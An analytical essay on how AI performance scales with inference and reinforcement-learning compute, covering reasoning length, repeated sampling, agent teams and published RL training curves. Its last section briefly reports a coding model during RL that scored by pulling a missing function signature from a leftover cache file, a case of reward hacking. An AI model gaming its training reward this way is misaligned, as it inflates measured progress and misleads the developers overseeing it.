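The warning about cost is right, but the line is weaker evidence of a flaw in the method, since much of its shape comes from the test. A benchmark with tasks of many lengths gives a smooth line even if the model solves each task efficiently, because each larger budget brings more tasks within reach. On a benchmark whose tasks were all equally demanding, the same model's score would rise from low to high within a small range of budgets. Ord's broader position, restated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), doesn't depend on any single chart. He argues that all kinds of compute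 scaling give steady gains from exponentially growing inputs, and that no input can grow exponentially forever.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

The early curves come from models that wrote one chain of thought and then answered. In 2026 developers mostly use models as agents, which run programs, read the results and keep working for hours. The best measurements of agents come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests of software engineering, mathematics, cybersecurity and health care, each run with a range of token budgets.

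The slopes look similar to the old ones, but AISI doesn't state whether its percentage gains are percentage points or relative increases. The last column of the table assumes percentage points.

| Models and test | Source | Growth in tokens | Gain | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME | Ord, from OpenAI's chart | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MATH level 5 | Ord | 30 times | 28 points | 19 |
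| Frontier agents, software tasks | AISI | 10 times (1 to 10 million) | about 25% | 25 |
| Frontier agents, Humanity's Last Exam | AISI | 5 times (1 to 5 million) | about 22% | 31 |

If the percentages are relative, the slope has fallen by half or more. A 25% relative gain from a score of 50% would reach only 62.5%, a rise of 12.5 points or 0.5 in log-odds. The percentages seem more likely to be points, because the post discusses absolute success rates throughout, and AISI found in earlier work on cybersecurity tasks that each doubling of the budget raised success by the same absolute amount. In that case, the slope has held up fairly well on tasks of this kind, at budgets of millions of tokens per task, compared with the 64,000 allowed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest setting.

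*Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the paper on AISI's experiments, describes a set-up that combined larger budgets with context compaction and repeated submission, so these are not curves for a single chain. Compaction condenses the earlier part of a long transcript so that the agent can keep working. Repeated submission lets the agent hand in another answer, guided by its own judgement or by minimal feedback on whether the last one was correct. Some of the gain at ten million tokens therefore comes from extra tries, and the published totals don't separate that part from the effect of longer reasoning.

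More compute did not help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work by running code or trying an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. This agrees with Epoch AI's earlier finding about fiction, and with the fact that a round of checking raises the score only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

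Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, according to AISI. One of its measures is the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Across frontier models released over the past year, the upward trend in this horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who sets a low token limit would therefore underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving. Despite the average gains, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

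Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers a reason why recent curves extend so far. A model may improve with extra compute only up to the largest amount it used per task in training, or it may keep improving beyond that, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Some models now do this, and Tillman expects both the ceiling and the slope to rise as laboratories get better at managing long contexts and coordinating several agents. If so, the 2024 slopes are a poor guide to how future models will respond to very large compute budgets.

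### Ten times the tokens against ten times the time

People also do better with more time, so it is fair to compare an AI's curve with a human one. In 2026 Ord asked whether an AI benefits as much from ten times as many tokens as a person does from ten times as long on a task. A chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, as he reads it, suggests that the agents of that time did not. The chart plots time horizon against cost. The human curve is close to a straight line, since an engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. Ord notes that this is unsurprising, because METR defines the horizon by human working time. The AI agents' curves all rise more slowly as cost increases and eventually flatten.

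Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, disputes what follows from the bend. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* divides an agent's curve into two parts. In the first part, tokens grow in proportion to the size of the task, as a person's hours do, so the agent's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. In the second, each further gain takes more and more compute. Better models extend the first part to longer tasks. On this view, higher spending on a model that now does longer tasks doesn't indicate poor returns, because longer tasks take more work for people too. Ord's argument then depends on how much recent progress came from each part of the curve.

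AISI's evidence on this is mixed. For 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against the time the task would take a person. The tokens followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long took between five and ten times the tokens. That scaling is at least as good as a person's, which supports Redwood Research. But AISI also gives a rougher summary, in which agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. From a minute to an hour, the time grows by a factor of 60 and the tokens by something like 1,000, which is much worse than proportional.

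The horizon figures fit the rougher summary better. A token budget 20 times larger made the horizon 7 times longer, or about 4.5 times longer per tenfold increase, whereas a person's horizon would by definition grow tenfold. Both measures can be accurate, since one records the success that used the fewest tokens by any agent and the other requires a single model to succeed four times out of five. The extra tokens may be needed for reliability at a given task length.

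METR instead compares agents and people by how much progress each makes for a given amount of money, because an employer can spend a dollar on either. METR (2026) generally draws the agent's curve as flattening sooner than the human one, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. The two curves cross at a budget METR calls the expenditure horizon. Agents make more progress than people on budgets below it and less on budgets above it.

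METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran several agents on the same problem, spending more than $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR measured the results again, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000, at most slightly more than the cost of a single 1% improvement by a human.

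This is weak evidence about reasoning tokens in particular, because experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR says its set-up is probably inefficient, but doubts that cheaper experiments would move the crossing point much. It attributes the flattening to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, running it for longer or running it again adds little, while a person can go on to find harder ones. METR expects that at some point agents' returns will stop diminishing faster than people's. The curves would then no longer cross, and there would be no expenditure horizon to measure.

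## When does longer reasoning stop helping, and do parallel attempts do better?

Most of the curves so far came from letting a single attempt run longer. A developer with ten times the inference compute could instead make ten attempts of the original length and keep the best, or have ten agents work on the task together. The best choice depends mainly on whether later steps of the problem need the results of earlier ones, and on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

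### Steps that have to wait

Squaring 7, dividing by 1,003 and keeping the remainder gives 49. Repeating this with each result gives 395, 560 and 664, so each number depends on the one before. Shortcuts exist for a divisor as small as 1,003, but cryptographers have built "time-lock puzzles" from the same calculation with enormous divisors, because they believe nobody can skip ahead without the divisor's prime factors. One attempt with room for a thousand squarings would reach the thousandth number, while a thousand attempts with room for ten squarings each would do ten times as much work in total and all stop at the tenth.

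Guessing a three-digit code is the opposite case. A thousand people can each try a different code at the same time, so the search takes only as long as one try, and nobody needs to know the others' results until a code works. Most real tasks fall between the two.

Language models also need sequential steps because of their architecture. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can draw on every earlier token at once but can only build on the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit in before the next token. Theorists had shown that, without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that suit a circuit of logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Such a circuit of reasonable size cannot determine whether a long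 string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma proved in 2024 that a chain of thought removes this limit. With T tokens of reasoning, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, even if every gate depends on the one before. For the string of digits, the model can write "odd" or "even" after each digit and update it at the next.

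The theorem shows what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may not find that setting. It also does not show a gain from parallel attempts that cannot read one another's tokens. If a thousand separate chains each have T tokens, each chain is still limited to T tokens of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, represents a task as a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps must finish before others can start. Suppose a task has 100 steps of equal length, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 20. One agent needs 100 units of time. However many agents work on it, the task takes at least 20 units, so the speed-up is at most fivefold, even if coordination takes no time. Five agents reach that limit only if there are always enough steps ready to keep them all busy. If the task is a chain of 19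 steps followed by 81 that can run in parallel, five agents need 36 units, and adding a sixth still saves time.

### When a longer chain flattens or backfires

A model does not always use extra reasoning tokens well. *s1* (2025) tested a crude way to make a model reason for longer. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software replaced the end marker with "Wait", and the model continued. This raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30, at about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. The methods tried in *s1* eventually stopped improving the score, reached the limit on how much text the model could hold, or failed to control the length of the reasoning.

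A small calculation suggests why forced checking levels off. Suppose each round of checking corrects a wrong answer half the time and spoils a right answer 5% of the time. A model that starts at 40% goes to 68%, then 81%, then 86%, and creeps towards a ceiling of 91%. The ceiling is

*f* / (*f* + *s*),

where *f* is the chance of fixing a wrong answer and *s* the chance of spoiling a right one. The starting score doesn't enter into it. So a model that starts at 99%, because the question is easy, falls to 95% after one round and 93% after two, heading for the same 91% from above. On this model, longer reasoning is most likely to do harm on questions that the model would have answered correctly at once.

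*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tests designed so that longer reasoning lowers the score. The simplest prompts describe two things, such as an apple and an orange, and end by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Between the description and the question are one to five distractors, which are either statements about probabilities and other numbers or snippets of Python code. Nine reasoning models answered 2,500 questions with each type of distractor.

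The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they prompted the model to reason more or less, using a token budget and phrases such as "think harder". Second, they let the model choose the length, sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared the accuracy of the shortest and longest answers.

With little or no reasoning, the models answered almost all the questions with misleading numbers correctly. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it was asked to reason for longer, and its accuracy on questions with Python snippets fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady on the questions with misleading numbers and improved with longer reasoning on those with Python snippets. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when it chose how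 long to reason.

When five answers to one question differ in length, the long ones may be long because the model had already gone wrong and was trying to recover. Ranking answers within a question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it cannot remove this effect. The declines under a requested budget are better evidence that the longer reasoning itself caused them, although the models followed those requests only loosely. On logic puzzles of the "who owns the zebra" type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini all improved when asked to reason for longer, but when answers to the same question were ranked by length, the longest tended to be worse.

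The reasoning text gives some idea of the cause. Models often started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. This habit helps on exam questions, where every number usually matters. The wording of a question also mattered. When the researchers worded a trivial question to resemble a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractors in the prompt, plausibly because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

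In a third kind of test, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, some models shifted from a sensible first guess about which facts matter to a plausible but wrong one. A few worked examples largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues had to construct the cases in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. On the standard arithmetic tests they also tried, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Their results show that longer reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

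All nine models came out in the first half of 2025, several generations ago, and the larger 2026 measurements do not settle whether current models behave the same way. When AISI raised token budgets, scores on the medical test HealthBench levelled off rather than falling. But agents could stop before using their full budget, so the test would not have shown the effect of forcing them to overthink. Some newer models also reason more briefly by default, which would make the effect rarer without removing it.

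### Many attempts and a checker

Repeated sampling avoids the problem of a model abandoning a right answer as it keeps reasoning, because each attempt starts afresh. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls it the most common form of test-time scaling, and distinguishes two ways of choosing an answer, verification and consensus. Verification is easier to analyse.

Suppose a model solves a problem with chance *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a checker recognises a right answer whenever one appears, the chance of solving the problem within *n* attempts is therefore

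1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a single problem, this curve rises steeply. If *p* is 1%, ten attempts solve the problem 10% of the time, a hundred attempts 63% of the time, and a thousand attempts nearly always. Almost all of the rise happens over two tenfold increases in *n*, around *n* = 1/*p*.

A benchmark contains problems with many values of *p*. Imagine one where *p* is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1, so that as many problems fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 10 and certainty. These are the scores with a perfect checker:

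| Attempts | Problem with *p* = 10% | Problem with *p* = 1% | Problem with *p* = 0.1% | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The last column gains 21, 24, 24 and 17 points. Away from the two ends, the average is about (ln *n* + 0.58) / ln 10,000, so a tenfold increase in *n* adds ln 10 / ln 10,000, or a quarter. This is because the problems span four tenfold steps of difficulty, and each tenfold increase in attempts brings another quarter of them within reach. If they spanned eight steps, each tenfold increase in attempts would add 12.5 points.

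This calculation accounts for the nearly straight lines that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found with repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

A factor of 250 is 2.4 tenfold increases, so the gain is about 17 points per tenfold, or 0.8 in log-odds. The o1 curve on AIME rose by 30 points, or 1.4 in log-odds. This weakly supports Ord's guess that o1's longer chains beat brute force, but the models and tests differ, and the spread of difficulty alone can change the slope. In the 56% figure, a bug also counts as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer with a new bug would not have in advance.

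Brown and colleagues also found that the curve fits an exponentiated power law, in which the logarithm of the score shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of attempts. By the formula above, however, the chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than any power. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference by noting that a benchmark has a long tail of problems with a very small *p*. Each problem still follows the exponential curve, but after many attempts the average depends almost entirely on the tail.

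Suppose, for example, that the share of problems with a per-attempt success chance *p* below *x* is *x*^0.3, which puts about one problem in eight below 1 in 1,000. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail, over that distribution gives a failure rate that falls roughly as *n*^(−0.3). One attempt leaves 77% of the benchmark unsolved, ten leave 44%, a hundred 22% and a thousand 11%. Each further tenfold increase in attempts halves what remains, although problems with *p* equal to zero are never solved. A researcher who knows the distribution of *p* can forecast this curve without running thousands of attempts, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how well they have estimated the share of problems with very low *p*.

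### Without a checker

Proof-checking software and good program tests can verify an answer, but nothing comparable exists for a medical opinion or a business plan. In those cases, developers usually run the model many times and take the most common answer.

Voting favors the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If the right answer turns up 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20%, a vote among enough attempts will almost always pick the right one. If the right answer turns up 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, a vote among a thousand attempts will almost always pick the wrong one, so voting does worse than a single attempt.

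This keeps the score low on the imaginary benchmark in the table. If the model's wrong answers to each problem are all the same, voting succeeds only where *p* is above one half, which is 7.5% of the problems, so voting over many attempts does worse than the 11% of a single attempt. If the wrong answers are so scattered that a right answer wins whenever *p* exceeds 10%, voting reaches 25%. A perfect checker would reach 98% with 10,000 attempts.

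Asking a second model to judge the answers can do better, but the judge's mistakes also limit the gains. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the judge accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, it accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. Only 9% of the accepted answers are then right, and making more attempts doesn't raise that percentage.

Comparing answers with each other is one way round this. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a proof by Chen and colleagues that the failure rate of repeated sampling falls as a power law if a judge compares the answers in a knockout tournament or a league. The judge only has to favour the right answer over a wrong one more often than chance, but a language model may not manage this when the wrong answer is tempting. The survey also notes that test-time compute has no universal scaling law, partly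 because results depend on the difficulty of the problems and the accuracy of the feedback.

### Teams of agents

Independent attempts can't use each other's discoveries. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents share their findings through a common directory, without assigning them roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of *k* communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4*k* independent ones. The advantage grew with team size, so adding agents helped more when they could communicate. Scores were still low, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 solving at most 8.0% of the tasks.

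Two of their other tests had a numerical score that the agents could improve bit by bit:

| Task | Best of four independent agents | Team of four | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes into a space (higher is better) | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits (lower is better) | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

Four agents beat the best known human solution to the second task. But Park and colleagues found that independent agents can do better when compute is limited or when nothing clearly measures progress. Similarly, in single attempts, extra compute helps most when the task gives clear feedback.

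The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a comparison of a single agent with five kinds of team on two tests of multi-step reasoning, using four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. With equal compute, the single agent almost always matched or beat every team. The researchers attribute this to the risk of losing information at every handover between agents, whereas a single agent keeps all of it in one line of reasoning. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that extra agents brought large gains on tasks that divide into parallel parts, but small gains or losses on tasks with many dependent steps.

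Product comparisons often use unequal budgets. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites an Anthropic result in which a team built on Claude outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research test. The team used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes many gains of this kind to the extra tokens. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building software, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort each. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI considers raising a single agent's effort an alternative worth weighing.

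In his essay *Swarm Scaling*, Ord tries to turn such results into a scaling rule and treats a swarm, or large team of agents, as another form of inference scaling (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, so each wrote about half as many as the single agent. Working in parallel, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

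To generalise, Ord borrows a parameter, λ, that economists use for researchers "stepping on toes", or duplicating and obstructing one another's work. Multiplying the number of agents by ten is worth 10^λ times as many tokens in a single agent, which Ord puts at three to five times. That makes λ about 0.5 to 0.7. The four-agent case fits the lower end, since 4^0.5 is 2. The shortfall compounds as the swarm grows:

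| Agents | Worth this many times one agent's tokens | Tokens spent per useful token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 3.3 |
| 100 | 9 to 25 | 4 to 11 |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 | 8 to 37 |

If ten times the tokens in one chain add 30 points, ten times the agents would add about 14 to 21. Parallel agents can still be worth the extra money because they finish sooner. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second needs 28 hours to write ten million tokens and nearly 12 days to write a hundred million, and spending more cannot make a single chain finish faster. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because a runaway acceleration of AI research would be less likely if adding agents helped less.

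The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) accepts that more agents solve many problems faster but argues that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Shrinking gains are consistent with Ord's λ, which converts agents into tokens. Scores rise only with the logarithm of tokens, so even a λ of 0.7 gives a flattening curve on Naam's plot of ability against the number of agents. Ord and Naam differ more over whether the gains eventually stop. Naam concedes that experimental data are scarce, and his chart extrapolates to a billion agents. An introduction to his post notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. However, one success doesn't show how gains scale with the number of agents, and the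 underlying model was also very strong.

λ is also unlikely to stay fixed. In an experiment at Cursor, which makes coding tools, an old and a new design of agent swarm each built a copy of the database program SQLite from scratch. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that the better-coordinated swarm reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor sells this kind of product and ran the test itself, but it is at least plausible that developers can improve coordination.

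Adding agents might also become competitive with lengthening a single chain at many millions of tokens. Ord points out that the usual curves stop short of the limit on how much text a model can read at once, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that limit, compaction leaves a single agent working from a summary of its past reasoning, much as the members of a swarm work from summaries of one another's. Ord guesses that the curve would bend to a slightly lower slope there.

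## What do the published training curves show for reinforcement learning?

Measuring the return to RL compute requires copies of the model saved during training and a record of the compute used up to each one. Usually only the developer has these, so outsiders can't measure it the way they measure the return to longer reasoning. OpenAI has released two charts of performance against RL compute, one for o1 and one for o3, both on versions of the AIME maths contest. Ord knows of no others from OpenAI, and he bases his estimate of the RL slope mainly on these two.

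### The o1 and o3 charts

The o1 chart comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which shows it beside the inference panel. Both panels show how often o1 solved an AIME problem in a single attempt. OpenAI reported that performance improved smoothly with both kinds of compute. It also said that the constraints on scaling RL differ substantially from those on pretraining, but did not explain how.

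Ord reads the RL panel as a rise from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in compute. The o3 chart, from OpenAI's April 2025 launch video, covers a thousandfold increase in training compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. On that chart the score rises from about 26% to 88%.

| Chart | Growth in compute | Score | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
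| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 0.76 |
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 |

On either measure, the RL slope is about half the inference slope. Ten times the RL compute doubles the odds of a right answer, while ten times the inference compute quadruples them. On the o1 panel, a hundredfold increase in RL compute doubles the odds twice, from 1 to 2 (33%) to 2 to 1 (about 66%).

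Ord's best-known figure follows from this. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute and multiplies the odds by 16. Each tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the odds, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the RL compute. Doing the calculation in percentage points instead gives about 4,300 times on the o1 panel and 7,400 times on the o3 chart, so 10,000 is a rough figure. Small differences in slope change the multiple a lot because the slope is in the exponent.

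Reading scores off a chart adds some error, but probably not enough to explain why the RL slope is lower than the inference slope. If each end of the o1 panel were off by three points, the gain would lie between 27 and 39 points, and the RL slope would be between 45% and 65% of the inference slope. The two o1 panels are also easier to compare because OpenAI drew both for the same model on the same kind of test. A slope depends on how widely the difficulty of the questions varies, and that should affect both panels alike. The o3 chart has no matching inference panel, so Ord compares it with the general pattern for inference, in which scores rise from 20% to 80% as compute increases 100-fold.

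The o3 chart also adds less evidence than its four tenfold increases in compute suggest, because the first three retrace o1's training and only the last is certainly new.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 does not report how long the model could reason at each point of the RL panel. Models often write longer chains of thought as RL proceeds. If later copies of o1 reasoned for longer, some of the rise came from inference compute, and the slope for RL alone is lower than 16 points. The same doubt applies to o3, because OpenAI (2025) described an extra order of magnitude in "both training compute and inference-time reasoning" for that model.

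The RL charts also track models during training, whereas in the pretraining experiments researchers trained a separate model for each compute budget. A copy saved one hundredth of the way through a long run is probably worse than the best model a developer could make with a hundredth of the compute, because a developer with the smaller budget would choose settings to suit it. The left end of the curve would then be too low and the slope too steep, which would overstate the gains from RL compute.

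OpenAI concluded from the same data that large-scale RL shows the "more compute = better performance" trend of GPT-series pretraining. This is compatible with Ord's reading, because a curve can keep rising with every tenfold increase in compute and still rise half as fast as another.

### The token counts

Ord's other evidence is that o3 and GPT-5 each needed only about a third of the previous model's tokens to reach the same score. To see why that bears on RL, suppose the gains from the two kinds of compute simply add:

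score = *a* + *s* × log₁₀(inference compute) + (*s*/2) × log₁₀(RL compute),

where *s* is the inference slope and the RL slope is half of it. Ten times the RL compute then adds *s*/2 to the score. Adding the same amount through inference takes half a tenfold, which is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. So a model with ten times the RL compute should match its predecessor's score with about a third of the tokens.

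The calculation works only if the RL compute really did grow tenfold. If it grew by some other factor, the same saving in tokens implies a different slope:

| Growth in RL compute between models | RL slope as a share of the inference slope |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 105% |
| 10 times | 50% |
| 30 times | 34% |
| 100 times | 25% |

OpenAI stated the tenfold increase in RL compute for o3 but did not state one for GPT-5. Ord wrote only that the GPT-5 result would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times the RL compute of o3. If it had three times as much, the same chart would show that scaling RL compute is as effective as scaling inference compute. The GPT-5 comparison is therefore consistent with the half-slope rule but can't confirm it.

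Outsiders can't work out the missing compute multiple from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warns that a strong score is a poor guide to how much reasoning training a model had. Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and it is unclear how much of this counts as reasoning training.

GPT-5 may also have started from a better base model. In a small experiment described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor gave an open coding model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through an identical RL run. Versions with lower loss had higher reward after the same number of RL steps. The base model is less of a concern when comparing o1 with o3, because the two have almost the same pretraining loss.

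OpenAI compared o1 and o3 on performance for a given cost, but Ord treats the comparison as one of tokens. The two are equivalent only if a token costs the same on both models. If o3's tokens were a third cheaper, a threefold saving in cost would be a twofold saving in tokens, and ten times the RL compute would be worth 0.3 orders of magnitude of inference instead of 0.5. Developers can also train a model to be concise, which saves tokens without much extra RL compute. Any improvement in OpenAI's RL methods between the two models would lower the token count as well, but Ord attributes the whole saving to compute.

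Even so, the comparison has an advantage over the training charts because it doesn't matter if o3 tends to reason for longer than o1. The o1-to-o3 step is a decent check on the half-slope rule, and most of its likely errors would mean the true return to RL compute is lower than estimated.

### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve by reasoning for longer, extra inference compute often seems more efficient than extra RL compute. But it takes the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because the evidence is a few points on charts without numbers, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

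The labelled copy of the o1 chart shows a factor of 100 in compute on both the RL and inference panels. The absolute amounts are still secret, but the slope can be calculated without them, because changing the units of compute shifts the line sideways without changing its steepness. The labels don't add data points or show whether OpenAI changed the training tasks or the length of reasoning along the way.

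All of the data also come from one company, OpenAI. Ord acknowledges that he can't easily check the pattern elsewhere, since laboratories tend to keep their training curves confidential. He argues that no competitor can be scaling much better than OpenAI, because their base models and reasoning models are roughly as good. This argument is weak because it compares the models' performance without knowing how much compute each laboratory used. A laboratory whose RL slope was twice as steep could get the same gain from a 100-fold increase in compute as OpenAI got from a 10,000-fold increase, without outsiders noticing.

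Epoch AI's objection about early methods is that the charts may not apply to later models. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was a small share of the total training cost, so OpenAI had little reason to use the compute efficiently. Epoch AI expects that better methods, and especially better and more varied training tasks, have since made the slope steeper. Controlled experiments can test whether methods have that effect, but the charts can't. Even if the charts are accurate for o1 and o3, they could be a bad guide to a model trained in 2026.

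Epoch AI also notes that much of the RL effort since o3 has gone into tasks other than maths and coding. Suppose a developer has trained only on maths, then multiplies its RL compute by 100 and divides it equally among ten kinds of task. Maths gets ten times as much compute as before, and if training on the other nine doesn't affect maths, the AIME score rises by about 16 points. A plot of that score against total RL compute would show a gain of about 8 points per tenfold increase, half the true slope for maths, and would leave out the gains on the other nine. This effect would distort a curve for GPT-5 or anything later much more than the curves for o1 and o3, because Epoch AI dates the shift to after those models.

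RL can also make a model capable of tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. Epoch AI gives many of METR's long tasks as examples. If a model's score on a benchmark levels off at 60% however long it reasons, and more RL raises that plateau to 70%, the ten-point gain has no equivalent in inference compute. Ord's factor of two applies only where both curves are still rising, as they were on AIME in 2024.

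Epoch AI notes in a footnote that Ord's figures for inference mostly leave out methods such as sampling many answers and choosing among them, so the returns to inference might be better than he estimates. OpenAI's launch figures for o1 give some idea of how much these methods add. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. In log-odds, that is about 0.3 per tenfold for voting and 0.5 per tenfold for the scoring function, both below the 0.69 for RL on the o1 panel. OpenAI had already set o1 to its longest reasoning, so these methods extended the inference curve past the end of the chart, but at a much lower slope.

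### Curves since o3

The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 leave out reinforcement learning (RL). Two other companies have published RL curves, but neither curve includes the gain per tenfold increase in compute.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plots the scores of the company's reasoning model against the number of RL steps, where a step is one round of attempts and adjustments. The share of training tasks solved rose log-linearly, and accuracy on tasks the model had not trained on grew smoothly. OpenAI found curves of the same shape with a different model.

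However, a tenfold increase in training steps can take more than ten times the compute. If the model's chains of thought double in length over that increase, the compute for generating them grows about twentyfold, or 1.3 tenfolds. A gain of 16 points per tenfold of steps would then be only about 12 points per tenfold of compute. For Muse Spark, the compute per step would have risen, fallen and risen again during training. Meta penalised long reasoning during RL, and on tests such as AIME the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and afterwards lengthened its answers again.

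Meta also plotted the share of training tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts, and that rose log-linearly too. Researchers watch this number because some have argued that RL mainly makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve sometimes. In that case, the single-attempt score would rise while the 16-attempt score stayed flat. Cursor found the same pattern as Meta in its Composer 2 coding model on held-out tasks, which are better evidence than training tasks, and concluded that RL had widened the range of problems the model could solve.

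That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the curves show. If RL raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 28%. The line for 16 attempts would then rise even though the older model could have solved the problem given enough attempts. The curves do rule out that RL helped only with problems that were already easy.

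Even a fully labelled curve can be hard to interpret. Cursor's later *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones throughout the run. A score on the training tasks would then stay level while the model improved. Cheating has the opposite effect, raising the score without making the model more capable. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program, and it was rewarded for working out a missing function signature from a leftover cache file. A slope measured on a fixed set of unseen tasks is therefore much more informative than one measured on the training tasks.

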